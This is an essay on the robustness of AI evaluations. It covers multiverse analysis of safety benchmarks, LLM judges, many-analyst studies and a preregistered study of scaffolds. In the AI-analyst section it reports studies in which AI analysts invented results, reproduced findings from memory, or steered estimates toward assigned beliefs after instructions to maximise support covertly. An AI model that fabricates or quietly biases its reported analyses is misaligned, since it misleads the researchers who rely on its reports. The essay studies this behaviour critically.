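Much of the instability on TruthfulQA and BBQ comes from mixing the two scoring methods. Li and colleagues say these methods measure different things, so they belong in separate multiverses by Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard. On ToxiGen and XSTest, however, reversal rates are at least as high with written answers alone as with the full set.

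Li and colleagues also tried a very narrow set: the minimal and detailed prompts, no worked examples and no sampling. Its four configurations gave these orders on TruthfulQA:

| Prompt | Scoring | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Written answer | Yi | Mistral | Qwen |
| Minimal | Option probabilities | Mistral | Qwen | Yi |
| Detailed | Written answer | Qwen | Yi | Mistral |
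| Detailed | Option probabilities | Mistral | Qwen | Yi |

Each model ranks both first and last at least once. A set this small can show that reversals happen but not how often, because a two–two split already gives the maximum rate of 50%.

The reversal rate also counts a lead of any size as a win. With fewer than 300 items per benchmark, two similar models will change places fairly often by chance. Li and colleagues repeated the narrow TruthfulQA test on three random 80% subsamples of the items, and the orders stayed the same apart from one tie. This is some evidence that the orders are stable, but it is weak because any two such subsamples share most of their items. Chance can't explain the largest movements. Qwen's TruthfulQA score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across the 48 configurations, and changing only the scoring method moved it by up to 46.8 pp.

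Li and colleagues ran two checks for faults that could have produced false reversals. With the step-by-step prompt, the harness could parse an average of only 88% of answers on ToxiGen and 91% on XSTest. When they dropped every configuration in which fewer than 95% of any model's answers could be parsed, all six orderings of the models on XSTest still occurred. An earlier audit of their code had found eight errors. The worst cut off the end of long prompts, so the question could be missing from a prompt with several worked examples. Correcting the errors changed individual results by up to 51 percentage points. A single bug in shared code can distort a large part of a multiverse, and the distorted results may agree with each other.

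### What small, compressed models can show

Li and colleagues stored the models' weights in four bits each so that the models would fit on a consumer graphics card. They repeated 54 of the results at 16 bits. The median change was 1.7 percentage points and the largest was 20.7, but the order of the three models matched in 17 of 18 comparisons. The compression therefore probably doesn't explain the reversals in the narrow set, but nobody has checked the other configurations.

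They also ran larger versions of two of the models in the narrow set. The table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest score, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Yi 9B | Yi 34B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| XSTest | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |

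The larger models were much steadier on ToxiGen and XSTest but no steadier on TruthfulQA and BBQ. So the XSTest result may well be specific to small models, while the sensitivity on TruthfulQA is harder to attribute to model size. Two model families are too few to establish a trend with size, and the study includes no proprietary models.

### Reading a specification curve

The upper part of a specification curve shows the results in order of size, usually with their confidence intervals. Below each result, marks show which options produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that option probably has a large effect on the results. In Poldrack's penguin example, every negative result sits above a mark for leaving out species.

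*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports a set of results small enough to print as a table. GPT-4.1 judged answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers in pairs. Yorke kept the answers the same and varied three parts of the judge's instructions: the criteria, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict, and whether the task was described as coding assistance. A score above 50 favours GPT-4.1 mini.

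| Score | Criteria | Judge's output | Coding description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53.87 | Original | Reasons, then verdict | Yes |
| 53.45 | Original | Reasons, then verdict | No |
| 53.09 | Accuracy first | Reasons, then verdict | Yes |
| 52.96 | Accuracy first | Reasons, then verdict | No |
| 49.92 | Original | Verdict only | Yes |
| 49.74 | Accuracy first | Verdict only | Yes |
| 49.48 | Accuracy first | Verdict only | No |
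| 49.36 | Original | Verdict only | No |

The split matches the output column exactly. Asking for the verdict alone lowers the score by 3.72 points on average, while the other two choices each change it by less than half a point. Three unchanged runs of the original set-up scored between 52.82 and 54.02, so the order within the top four could easily be noise.

The reversal rate here would be 50%, the maximum, but the evidence for a real reversal is weak. Without reasoning, the judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%, which moved the scores towards 50. The lower four results are closer to "no difference" than to a win for o3-mini. This is a good reason to plot the sizes of the differences as well as count their signs.

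One of Yorke's options, the coding description, is defensible only for the 253 prompts it describes accurately. The other 247 are mathematics problems. An analyst pruning this multiverse would keep the description for the coding prompts and drop it for the rest.

Yorke also ran every set-up at least twice, and the repeats matter more for individual prompts than for the average. Rerunning the original set-up changed the winner, or changed a win to a tie or back, on 21.2% of prompts. Switching to the accuracy-first criteria changed the result on 26.9% of prompts, only 6.7 percentage points more than the two set-ups' own reruns did on average. Without the repeats, it would be easy to attribute the full 26.9% to the new criteria.

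When choices interact, no single row of marks explains the curve. In Li and colleagues' written-answer results, interactions account for 41% to 54% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Prompt, decoding and worked examples together account for another 19% to 35%, and the choice of model for 2% to 25%. Changing one choice at a time would miss much of the variation due to interactions. The models' share is small partly because the three models chosen have similar abilities, and adding a weak model would raise it.

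### Three packages with the same settings

Separately from the 612 results, Li and colleagues compared three evaluation packages: EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Across the packages, one model's scores spanned 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ.

On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares full answers, Inspect compares letters, and HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the results. The prompts also differ. A model can assign a high probability to a true answer without choosing the matching letter, so these scores are not repeated measurements of one quantity.

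Separating these causes would require editing the task definitions inside the packages. Until someone does that, "package" is a poor fifth choice to vary in the multiverse, because it changes several things at once. A published score therefore needs to be reported with the package's name and version as well as the settings.

### Why 30 out of 48 is not a probability

If A wins 30 of 48 configurations, the count shows that both verdicts are possible under defensible choices. It doesn't show that A is better with a probability of 62.5%. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this mistake in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, and an earlier survey had called it the "illusion of probability". A probability would require some reason to think that each configuration is equally likely to be the right one, and the analyst has none, because the 48 are just the combinations that somebody thought of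 and could defend.

The share also depends on how finely the analyst divides the options, even when the models' behavior stays the same. Suppose A wins all 12 configurations that use option probabilities and 12 of the 36 that use written answers, spread evenly over the decoding settings. A's share is 24 out of 48, or 50%. If the analyst drops one of the two sampling temperatures, the share becomes 20 out of 36, or 56%. If the analyst instead gives the two scoring methods equal weight, the share is the average of 100% and 33%, or 67%.

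Padding a multiverse with near-identical analyses can make a result look robust without testing it. Linde and colleagues imagine calculating the mean of a billion observations a million times, leaving out a different unremarkable observation each time. The million results would agree almost perfectly and show nothing about robustness. Running a benchmark with ten prompts that differ only in punctuation would have the same problem. Adding poorly justified options can have the opposite effect, creating disagreement that no careful analyst would have produced.

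Weighting only partly solves the problem. An analyst can give each scoring method equal weight, or weight options by how often published studies use them, though a widely used option isn't necessarily a good one. The plan should state any weights, and it helps to report the unweighted results too.

Specifications also overlap, because they share items, answers and code. If k results all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of

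k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent results. With 48 specifications and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Agreement among 48 overlapping specifications can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks, and an ordinary significance test that treats them as 48 observations is wrong.

Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test allows for the overlap. It asks whether the whole set of results is more extreme than one would expect if no specification had a real effect. To compare two models, an analyst could proceed as follows:

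1. Compute the difference between the models under every specification and take the median.
2. For each item, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' results, and make the same swap in every specification.
3. Recompute all the differences and their median.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled median is at least as far from zero as the real one.

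If 100 of 5,000 shuffles are that extreme, p is about 0.02. Making the same swap in every analysis preserves the overlap among the 48 results, so the test doesn't treat them as independent.

A small p-value is evidence against the models being interchangeable, but it doesn't show that A is better under every specification. A large p-value is also ambiguous, because strong effects in opposite directions can leave a median near zero. Rohrer and colleagues report doubts about whether this null hypothesis matches what readers want to know. A newer method by Girardi and colleagues (2024) also flips signs at random, but it identifies which individual specifications remain significant after correcting for the number tested, so it is more useful for finding where a result holds.

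### Preferring some specifications to others

Some defensible specifications may be better than others, and cross-validation can help find them. The analyst compares specifications on one part of the data and tests the preferred one on the rest. METR used this method in its note on alternative curves. With LLM judges, an analyst could choose the set-up that best matches human labels on half of the items, then use the other half to estimate its error rates and compare the models. Reusing the first half would overstate the chosen judge's accuracy.

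The criterion has to reflect what the benchmark is meant to measure. Short and colleagues warn against preferring the specification with the largest effect, since bias can enlarge an effect too. Consistency alone is also a poor criterion. A harness that cuts off every reply will score 0% on both the first items and the held-back ones. In Yorke's study, the judge that gave only a verdict changed it on 5.6% of prompts when rerun, compared with 21.2% for the judge that reasoned first. The verdict-only judge was more repeatable partly because it called so many ties, and nobody compared either judge with human labels. Short and colleagues accept using quality checks to prune a multiverse for a particular purpose, but they don't think such checks can identify a best specification in general.

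### Good analyses hidden among bad ones

The most serious criticism of multiverse analysis is that it can obscure a sound analysis by including many poor ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that treating options as arbitrary alternatives exaggerates the uncertainty if some are biased, imprecise or aimed at a different question. Auspurg (2025) raised this objection to a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications, finding that many of the models were unjustified once the question was clear and that those models produced much of the disagreement.

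Rohrer and colleagues add that analysts often don't know which options are equivalent, so each may end up with a different multiverse. Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran a specification curve on three datasets about teenagers' well-being and found that it had only a small association with digital technology use. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disputed some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. The two teams had partly asked different questions, and running more specifications could not settle which question mattered. Several hundred analyses are also hard to criticise when each may have its own flaw.

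Defenders accept much of this criticism but say the solution is a better list of options. Linde and colleagues want analysts to justify every option, run separate multiverses for different questions and, ideally, have independent experts review the list before anyone sees results. Short and colleagues point out that a list can also be too narrow, which hides real uncertainty. A single analysis has the same problem, since its author makes the same choices without showing the alternatives.

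Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, defend the method mainly as a tool for criticism. If the purpose is to show what researchers could have reported, even options that answer different questions may belong in the multiverse, as long as researchers might plausibly have used them. Rohrer and colleagues are much more doubtful about using a multiverse to work out the true answer.

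Li and colleagues' study is strongest as criticism of this kind. It shows that an evaluator could report either of two opposite rankings using ordinary settings. It is much less informative about which model is more truthful, because that depends on what the person asking means by "truthful". Someone interested in what a model writes, rather than in which answers it assigns the highest probability, still has to find out which prompts and settings resemble the intended use.

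## Giving the same data to many analysts

A multiverse analysis includes only the choices that its author thought of and considered defensible. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give one dataset and one question to many people or AI systems, who work separately and choose their own specifications. The spread of results therefore reflects the choices analysts actually make as well as those they could make. If 80% of them find that model A beats model B, that figure describes real practice, unlike the share of multiverse configurations that favour A. Neither figure is the probability that A is better.

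The drawback is that analysts differ in many choices at once, so it can be hard to tell which ones matter. In 2022, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the choices the organisers could identify left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained.

### Human analysts

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

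Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams one set of brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams processed the scans the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result. Some teams reached different conclusions even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar.

The organisers of such studies may have picked questions on which they expected disagreement. To get a fairer picture, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalysed each claim, giving 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes agreed much less well. Only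 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate, and 57% were within 0.20.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst upheld the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of doing so, five analysts would all uphold the original conclusion for only about 22% of claims. So the disagreement is concentrated in some of the claims. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. Analysts with higher self-rated expertise agreed with the original results no more often than the rest. The analysts had the original papers, which may have made their choices more similar to the published ones.

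### AI models as analysts

Studies like these are slow to organise. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that one in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Bertran and colleagues had AI models do the analysis instead. They used three datasets: the football data, METR's randomised trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and American election surveys from 1948 to 2020. They told the models exactly which quantity to estimate, so the models couldn't disagree merely because they had measured different things.

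The analysts were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. In each run, the model chose the variables, exclusions and statistical method, wrote and ran the code, and stated whether the data supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor then read the whole transcript, scored it on 13 criteria and judged whether the analysis was valid. The auditor was needed, because in early runs some analysts could not open the data and invented their results, while others repeated the football findings from memory. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The pass rate depended heavily on the instructions:

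| Instructions to the analyst | Runs excluded |
| --- | --- |
| Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise support by any means and don't mention it | 57% |

Among the runs that passed the audit, estimates from the election surveys ranged from negative to positive, and analysts of the same dataset often reached opposite conclusions in all three datasets. The share of analysts who concluded that the hypothesis was supported was higher under the most biased instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The auditor removed many of the worst analyses, but the rest still leaned the way the instructions asked.

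The biased analysts reached their results through ordinary-looking choices. They removed outliers more often in the programming trial and tended to leave out the weights in the surveys. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts one human team's written specification for the football data, the estimates clustered around that team's result. Much of the spread therefore seems to come from choices the question leaves open rather than from careless execution.

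The most biased instructions amount to a request to cheat, so the 66 pp shift shows what a determined user can get. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used milder instructions in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief and otherwise told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human researchers with opposing views.

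The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged after that. When two agents got similar negative estimates, the anti-immigration agent accepted the result, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Agents then tended to report a specification that suited their belief. A gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

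### Screening the choices before running them

Gao and Xiao first had 150 Claude agents independently test six hypotheses about ten years of stock-market trading. Many of the agents made the same choices. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a procedure in which one agent lists the possible choices for a published paper and another rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. The second agent also picks the significance test before any estimate exists. A third agent runs the specifications, and a fourth checks the code. This procedure is closer to a multiverse analysis in which AI models list the choices than to a many-analyst study.

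They applied it to ten papers from one management journal, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. The agents reproduced every paper's original estimates. They proposed 1,857 options, of which the screening rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid, and they ran 1,755 specifications. A finding survives a specification if the estimate has the published direction and is significant at the 5% level. These are five of the ten papers:

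| Paper | Published direction | Survives | What mattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 30% | How the analyst defines the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | Which observations count as independent |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether units already affected by the policy serve as controls |
| H | 77% | 0% | Which significance test the analyst uses |
| J | 93% | 47% | Whether the method also finds an effect before the event |

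The main result usually kept its direction, but it usually lost statistical significance. Only two papers, neither of them in the table, had a main finding that survived in more than half of the specifications (78% and 67%).

Paper C shows how much one routine choice can matter. Whole regions received the treatment together, but the original analysis treated smaller units as independent. Correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150 but barely changed the estimate. A benchmark analyst would make the same mistake by counting eight attempts at one task as eight separate tasks.

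A high survival rate can also make a finding look more reliable than it is. Paper J's finding survived 91 specifications, but in 90 of them the method also detected an "effect" before the event that supposedly caused it. A low rate may only mean that the study was too small. The ten papers weren't a random sample, so they don't show how often published findings fail, but five of them contained an explicit claim about robustness or diagnostics that the paper's own data did not support.

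When Gao and Xiao had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For paper H, it chose a different significance test and found 38% survival instead of 0%. For another paper, it never proposed controlling for an existing trend, and it found 46% survival instead of 10%. A survival rate therefore depends on which model drew up and screened the list.

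### Where AI analysts go wrong together

AI analysts can agree because they share training rather than because the data are clear. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the stock-market data, and none worked with relative changes, as 58% of the human teams in the original finance study had. The wording of the task may have encouraged the agents' choice. But Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) also found in *AI “Errors”* that AI models repeating that study used a narrow set of methods, and that their estimates on complex tasks were systematically shifted from the human ones.

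The question about trading volume shows that such agreement can mislead. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. The Claude agents were split between the two measures, but 34 of the 35 agents running on OpenAI models counted shares, so the OpenAI agents' results nearly agreed. An organiser using only those models might have thought the question had one clear answer.

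Letting the analysts read each other's work doesn't solve this. The spread of the Claude agents' results hardly changed after other AI agents gave them written reviews. The spread fell by 80–99% among agents using the same kind of measure after they saw five highly rated reports, but largely because they imitated those reports. Among agents measuring trading volume, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars.

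AI reviewers may also be poor at spotting invalid analyses. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports. On a sample of 40, a majority of three human experts passed 78%, and the AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time, so the comparison gives little evidence that the AI reviewer can tell which reports are flawed. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the auditor and one of the four analysts. As an analyst, it had the fewest runs excluded (18%, compared with 26% to 48% for the others). It may have been the best analyst, or it may have favoured work like its own when auditing.

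The low cost of these analyses makes the problem more serious. Each of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a researcher could run 100 for about $168 and publish the most convenient one. A reader who sees only that report may find nothing wrong with it.

Bertran and colleagues want researchers to run many audited analyses, with different models and instructions, and report the whole distribution of verdicts. They leave open how to test the auditors. As safeguards, Gao and Xiao recommend separating the agents that propose choices from those that judge them, combining proposals from several companies' models, and letting the original researchers respond before anyone publishes an assessment that names them.

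Miao and colleagues define the m-value as the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents sample and log many analyses. If 3 of 100 sampled analyses give a result at least that extreme, the m-value is about 0.03. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if people and agents drew from the same range of methods. The excess could mean that some people reported selectively, or that the agents explored too few methods, which would make ordinary human choices look extreme. A low m-value from AI agents is therefore weak evidence of selective reporting, but it is a good reason to ask why an analysis is unusual.

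### A feasible study of benchmark results

Nobody seems to have published a many-analyst study of AI benchmark results. The programming trial is on a related subject, but it measures how fast people work. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), one team analysed 56 benchmarks and found that all nine of its main results held with either of two LLM judges. That is a useful check, but the same team chose the question, the methods and the alternatives it tested.

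METR's public run-level data would suit a first study. The organisers could pick two AI models released about a year apart and ask, "How many times longer is the newer model's 50% time horizon?" Analysts could choose which curve to fit, how to weight the data, what to exclude and how to treat estimated human times. The organisers should replace the names of models and tasks with codes, because AI analysts may remember METR's published answer.

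With 40 human teams, the organisers could estimate the share reaching a given verdict to within about 15 percentage points. They could also run 240 AI analyses, 60 with each of four companies' models. A third of the AI analyses would get neutral instructions, a third would be told that the ratio is probably large, and a third that it is probably small. With 80 runs in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is also about 15 points, which is small enough to detect steering as strong as Bertran and colleagues found. The AI analyses would cost roughly $400 to $760 in total, based on the cost per run in the stock-market and immigration experiments.

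To check validity, the organisers would rerun all the code, and reviewers who can't see the estimates would judge the methods. Any AI reviewer should come from a company whose models weren't used as analysts. The organisers could also test each analysis on data with no systematic difference between the two models, much like the perturbation checks that Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They would create this data by swapping the two models' results at random, as in the joint test for a multiverse, but would swap each family of similar tasks as a block. Across 200 datasets shuffled this way, a sound 95% interval should exclude a ratio of 1 about ten times. The organisers could reject any analysis whose interval excludes 1 more than 20 times. This would catch analysts who treat closely related tasks as independent.

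Each analyst would report the ratio, a 95% interval, and a verdict on whether the horizon at least doubled. The main outcome would be the spread of the ratios between analysts, compared with the typical standard error they report. In Gao and Xiao's stock-market experiment, the spread (the range covered by the middle half of the estimates) was between 0.6 and 15 times the typical standard error. If the spread for the METR data were many times the typical standard error, intervals based on one analysis would be much too narrow. The organisers should give the result with and without the rejected analyses, because the validity rule is itself debatable.

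To explain the spread, the organisers would need to read the analysts' code as well as their reports. Balaji and colleagues built their software partly to find decisions that appear in the code but not in the written account. The organisers could then run a multiverse analysis of the most common choices to see which change the ratio.

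## Following one preregistered safety study from plan to result

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* tests whether a scaffold changes how safe a model looks on standard benchmarks. Gringras, who came to the subject from medicine, combined a public preregistration with blinded scoring, an equivalence test and specification curves. The first version came out in February 2026. The current version, from October 2026, revises several headline figures and withdraws some claims, so the study also shows how much a preregistered result can change after publication.

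### The plan

Gringras tested six models that were current in early 2026, one each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick), DeepSeek (V3.2) and Mistral (Large 2). The 2,617 items came from four benchmarks: 800 from BBQ, 817 from TruthfulQA, 500 of Anthropic's sycophancy items, and 500 from XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look suspicious. The models received each item in four ways:

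- Direct prompting sends the item in a single call.
- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer, which the first can then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split the task into sub-questions, answer them in separate calls and combine the results.

This design gives 62,808 answers, of which the October version analyses 60,112. The main test is a logistic regression:

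log-odds of a safe answer = benchmark effect + model effect + scaffold effect

"Safe" means a true answer on TruthfulQA and a correct refusal or reply on XSTest, so the pooled score describes this mix of tests, not a single property. Every item appears many times, so the standard errors are clustered by item.

Before scoring, software removed traces of the scaffold and any mention of the model's name from the answers. This blinding matters only for the XSTest and OR-Bench answers, about 19% of the total, which an LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash) scored. A program scored the rest by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key, so a judge's expectations could not bias those scores.

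### A significant effect that counts as zero

A non-significant result doesn't show that a scaffold is harmless, because a small study can miss a large effect. In an equivalence test, the analyst registers a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Gringras set the margin at ±2 percentage points, as the smallest difference that might plausibly change a decision to deploy a model. To pass, the whole 90% interval for the difference has to lie between −2 and +2.

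The pooled safety rate was 75.9% with direct prompting and 75.1% with ReAct, a difference of −0.8 pp (90% interval −1.19 to −0.30). The interval implies a standard error of about 0.27 pp, so the difference is about 2.8 standard errors below zero and about 4.6 above the −2 pp margin. ReAct probably lowers the safety rate (p = 0.017 after correction for three comparisons), but almost certainly by less than the margin.

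Much of this precision comes from testing every scaffold on the same items. Ignoring this pairing gives a 95% interval of −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero.

Whether such a small effect is statistically significant can depend on which models are included. The multi-agent scaffold also lowered the pooled rate by 0.8 pp, which is significant with all six models (p = 0.017) but not without Opus (p = 0.086). The finding of equivalence is more stable, since Gringras had already reported it for both scaffolds in February.

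The margin itself is open to argument. A difference of 0.8 pp means one more unsafe answer in about 133, or 7,500 in a million, and someone running a service of that size could reasonably want a narrower margin. The larger problem is that the pooled figure averages over effects that are far from zero. This table gives the change from direct prompting in percentage points, with an asterisk where the result is equivalent to zero within ±2 pp:

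| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | −0.21* | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28* | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63* | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48* | +6.68 |

Only four of the 12 comparisons pass the test. The multi-agent scaffold looks neutral because its loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel, and it would have failed if BBQ items had made up more of the mix.

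The critic seems to make models too cautious on BBQ. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on items whose text contains the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on items where "cannot be determined" is right. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the wording of the review instructions. The most insistent instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 percentage points (Opus) and 22.0 (Mistral). Insistent instructions to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score.

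### How splitting the task removed the answer options

Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety rate by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. Nearly all of the drop was on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which are multiple-choice tests.

To find out why, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions had answer options, but option labels reached only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions. The final call received the whole question, including the options, but it had to combine answers that the model had written without them.

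Gringras then ran a variant that gave the options to every call, using 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. The last column of this table is the share of the loss that the variant recovered:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
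| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Losing the options appears to explain most of the drop for Opus and none of it for Llama 4. These estimated shares of the drop are rough, with an interval for GPT-5.2 of 4% to 67%. The variant also told the model to take the options into account, so it changed more than one thing. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the drop. On a similar set of 200 items, asking for step-by-step reasoning changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 pp, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 pp.

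In February, Gringras went further, concluding in the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". Gringras argued that map-reduce made no difference when the answer format stayed the same. But in that experiment every call received the full question instead of a part of it, so the experiment couldn't show what splitting does. The October version acknowledges that the data can't show how much of the 7.3 pp came from lost options and how much from worse reasoning.

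The 7.3 pp figure is also specific to this scaffold. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 pp, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by only 4 pp. The LangChain version includes the original question in every call. Someone deploying an agent should therefore check what each call contains before applying the figure to that agent. Ordinary users also rarely supply answer options, so part of the loss may not occur outside multiple-choice tests.

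### The same items with and without options

The missing options led Gringras to test the answer format directly. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The items included safety questions, questions from MMLU and ten factual questions about AI, which served as a control.

| Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
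| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

On the safety items, models looked 5 to 20 percentage points safer when they answered without multiple-choice options. The format can also change which model looks better. On the 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion more often than Opus in multiple choice (57.1% against 42.1%) but less often in open answers (60.0% against 75.0%). This reversal needs a larger test, because Opus was also ahead in multiple choice on the main study's 500 items (49.0% against 42.5%).

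Only the open answers went to an LLM judge, so a lenient judge could produce part of the gap even if the models behaved identically. In February, Gringras argued that a lenient judge would also have raised the scores on MMLU and the factual control, which didn't happen. But the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could be lenient on one and strict on another. The control also has only ten items, and its interval runs from −16 to +15 pp. Some MMLU questions refer to options that the model could no longer see, and leaving out three of them cuts the MMLU gap under direct prompting from 8.8 to 6.0 pp.

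An analyst could test the scoring separately by replacing each chosen letter with the text of that option and giving it to the same judge. If the judge scored these answers higher than the program did, some of the gap would be scoring error. Finding errors that occur only in free text would still require human scorers who don't know which model wrote the answer, and Gringras names this kind of blinded scoring as the stronger check.

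### Two models moving in opposite directions

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy result by only 0.4 pp. The figures below are the shares of answers that did not simply side with the user:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
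| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |

With about 500 items per model, changes of 17 and 19 pp are too large to be due to chance. But Opus and Llama 4 both end up near 30%, so their changes have opposite signs partly because they started far apart. An analyst who tested only Opus would conclude that map-reduce makes models more sycophantic, but would conclude the opposite from Llama 4 alone.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When they mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer agreed with the user 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Opus wrote such sub-questions for half of the items and Llama 4 for a quarter. But DeepSeek mentioned these details even more often than Opus and changed much less. Gringras also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the sub-questions are only a possible explanation.

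### Scoring refusals by keyword

In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras detected refusals with a phrase search instead of the preregistered LLM judge and found that the results were unstable. The October version uses the judge and compares the two methods on 11,622 answers. Their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A phrase search tends to classify long refusals that include an explanation as partial compliance, and scaffolds produce many long answers.

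Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It put the share of sub-question answers that leaked harmful information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% under the judge's scoring. It also showed DeepSeek becoming 14.2 pp softer on borderline requests, while the judge's scores showed it becoming 3.6 pp stricter. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces refusals of harmless requests, held under both methods, with a reduction of 15.3 pp under keyword scoring and 13.7 pp under the judge's.

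The judge is clearly better than the phrase search, but its accuracy is less certain, and agreement with Opus or GPT-5.2 does not replace human labels. Opus agreed with the judge on 94.7% of 3,451 records. GPT-5.2 rescored a much smaller sample from the same benchmarks, and its agreement with the judge was only 0.49 on the scale from 0 to 1.

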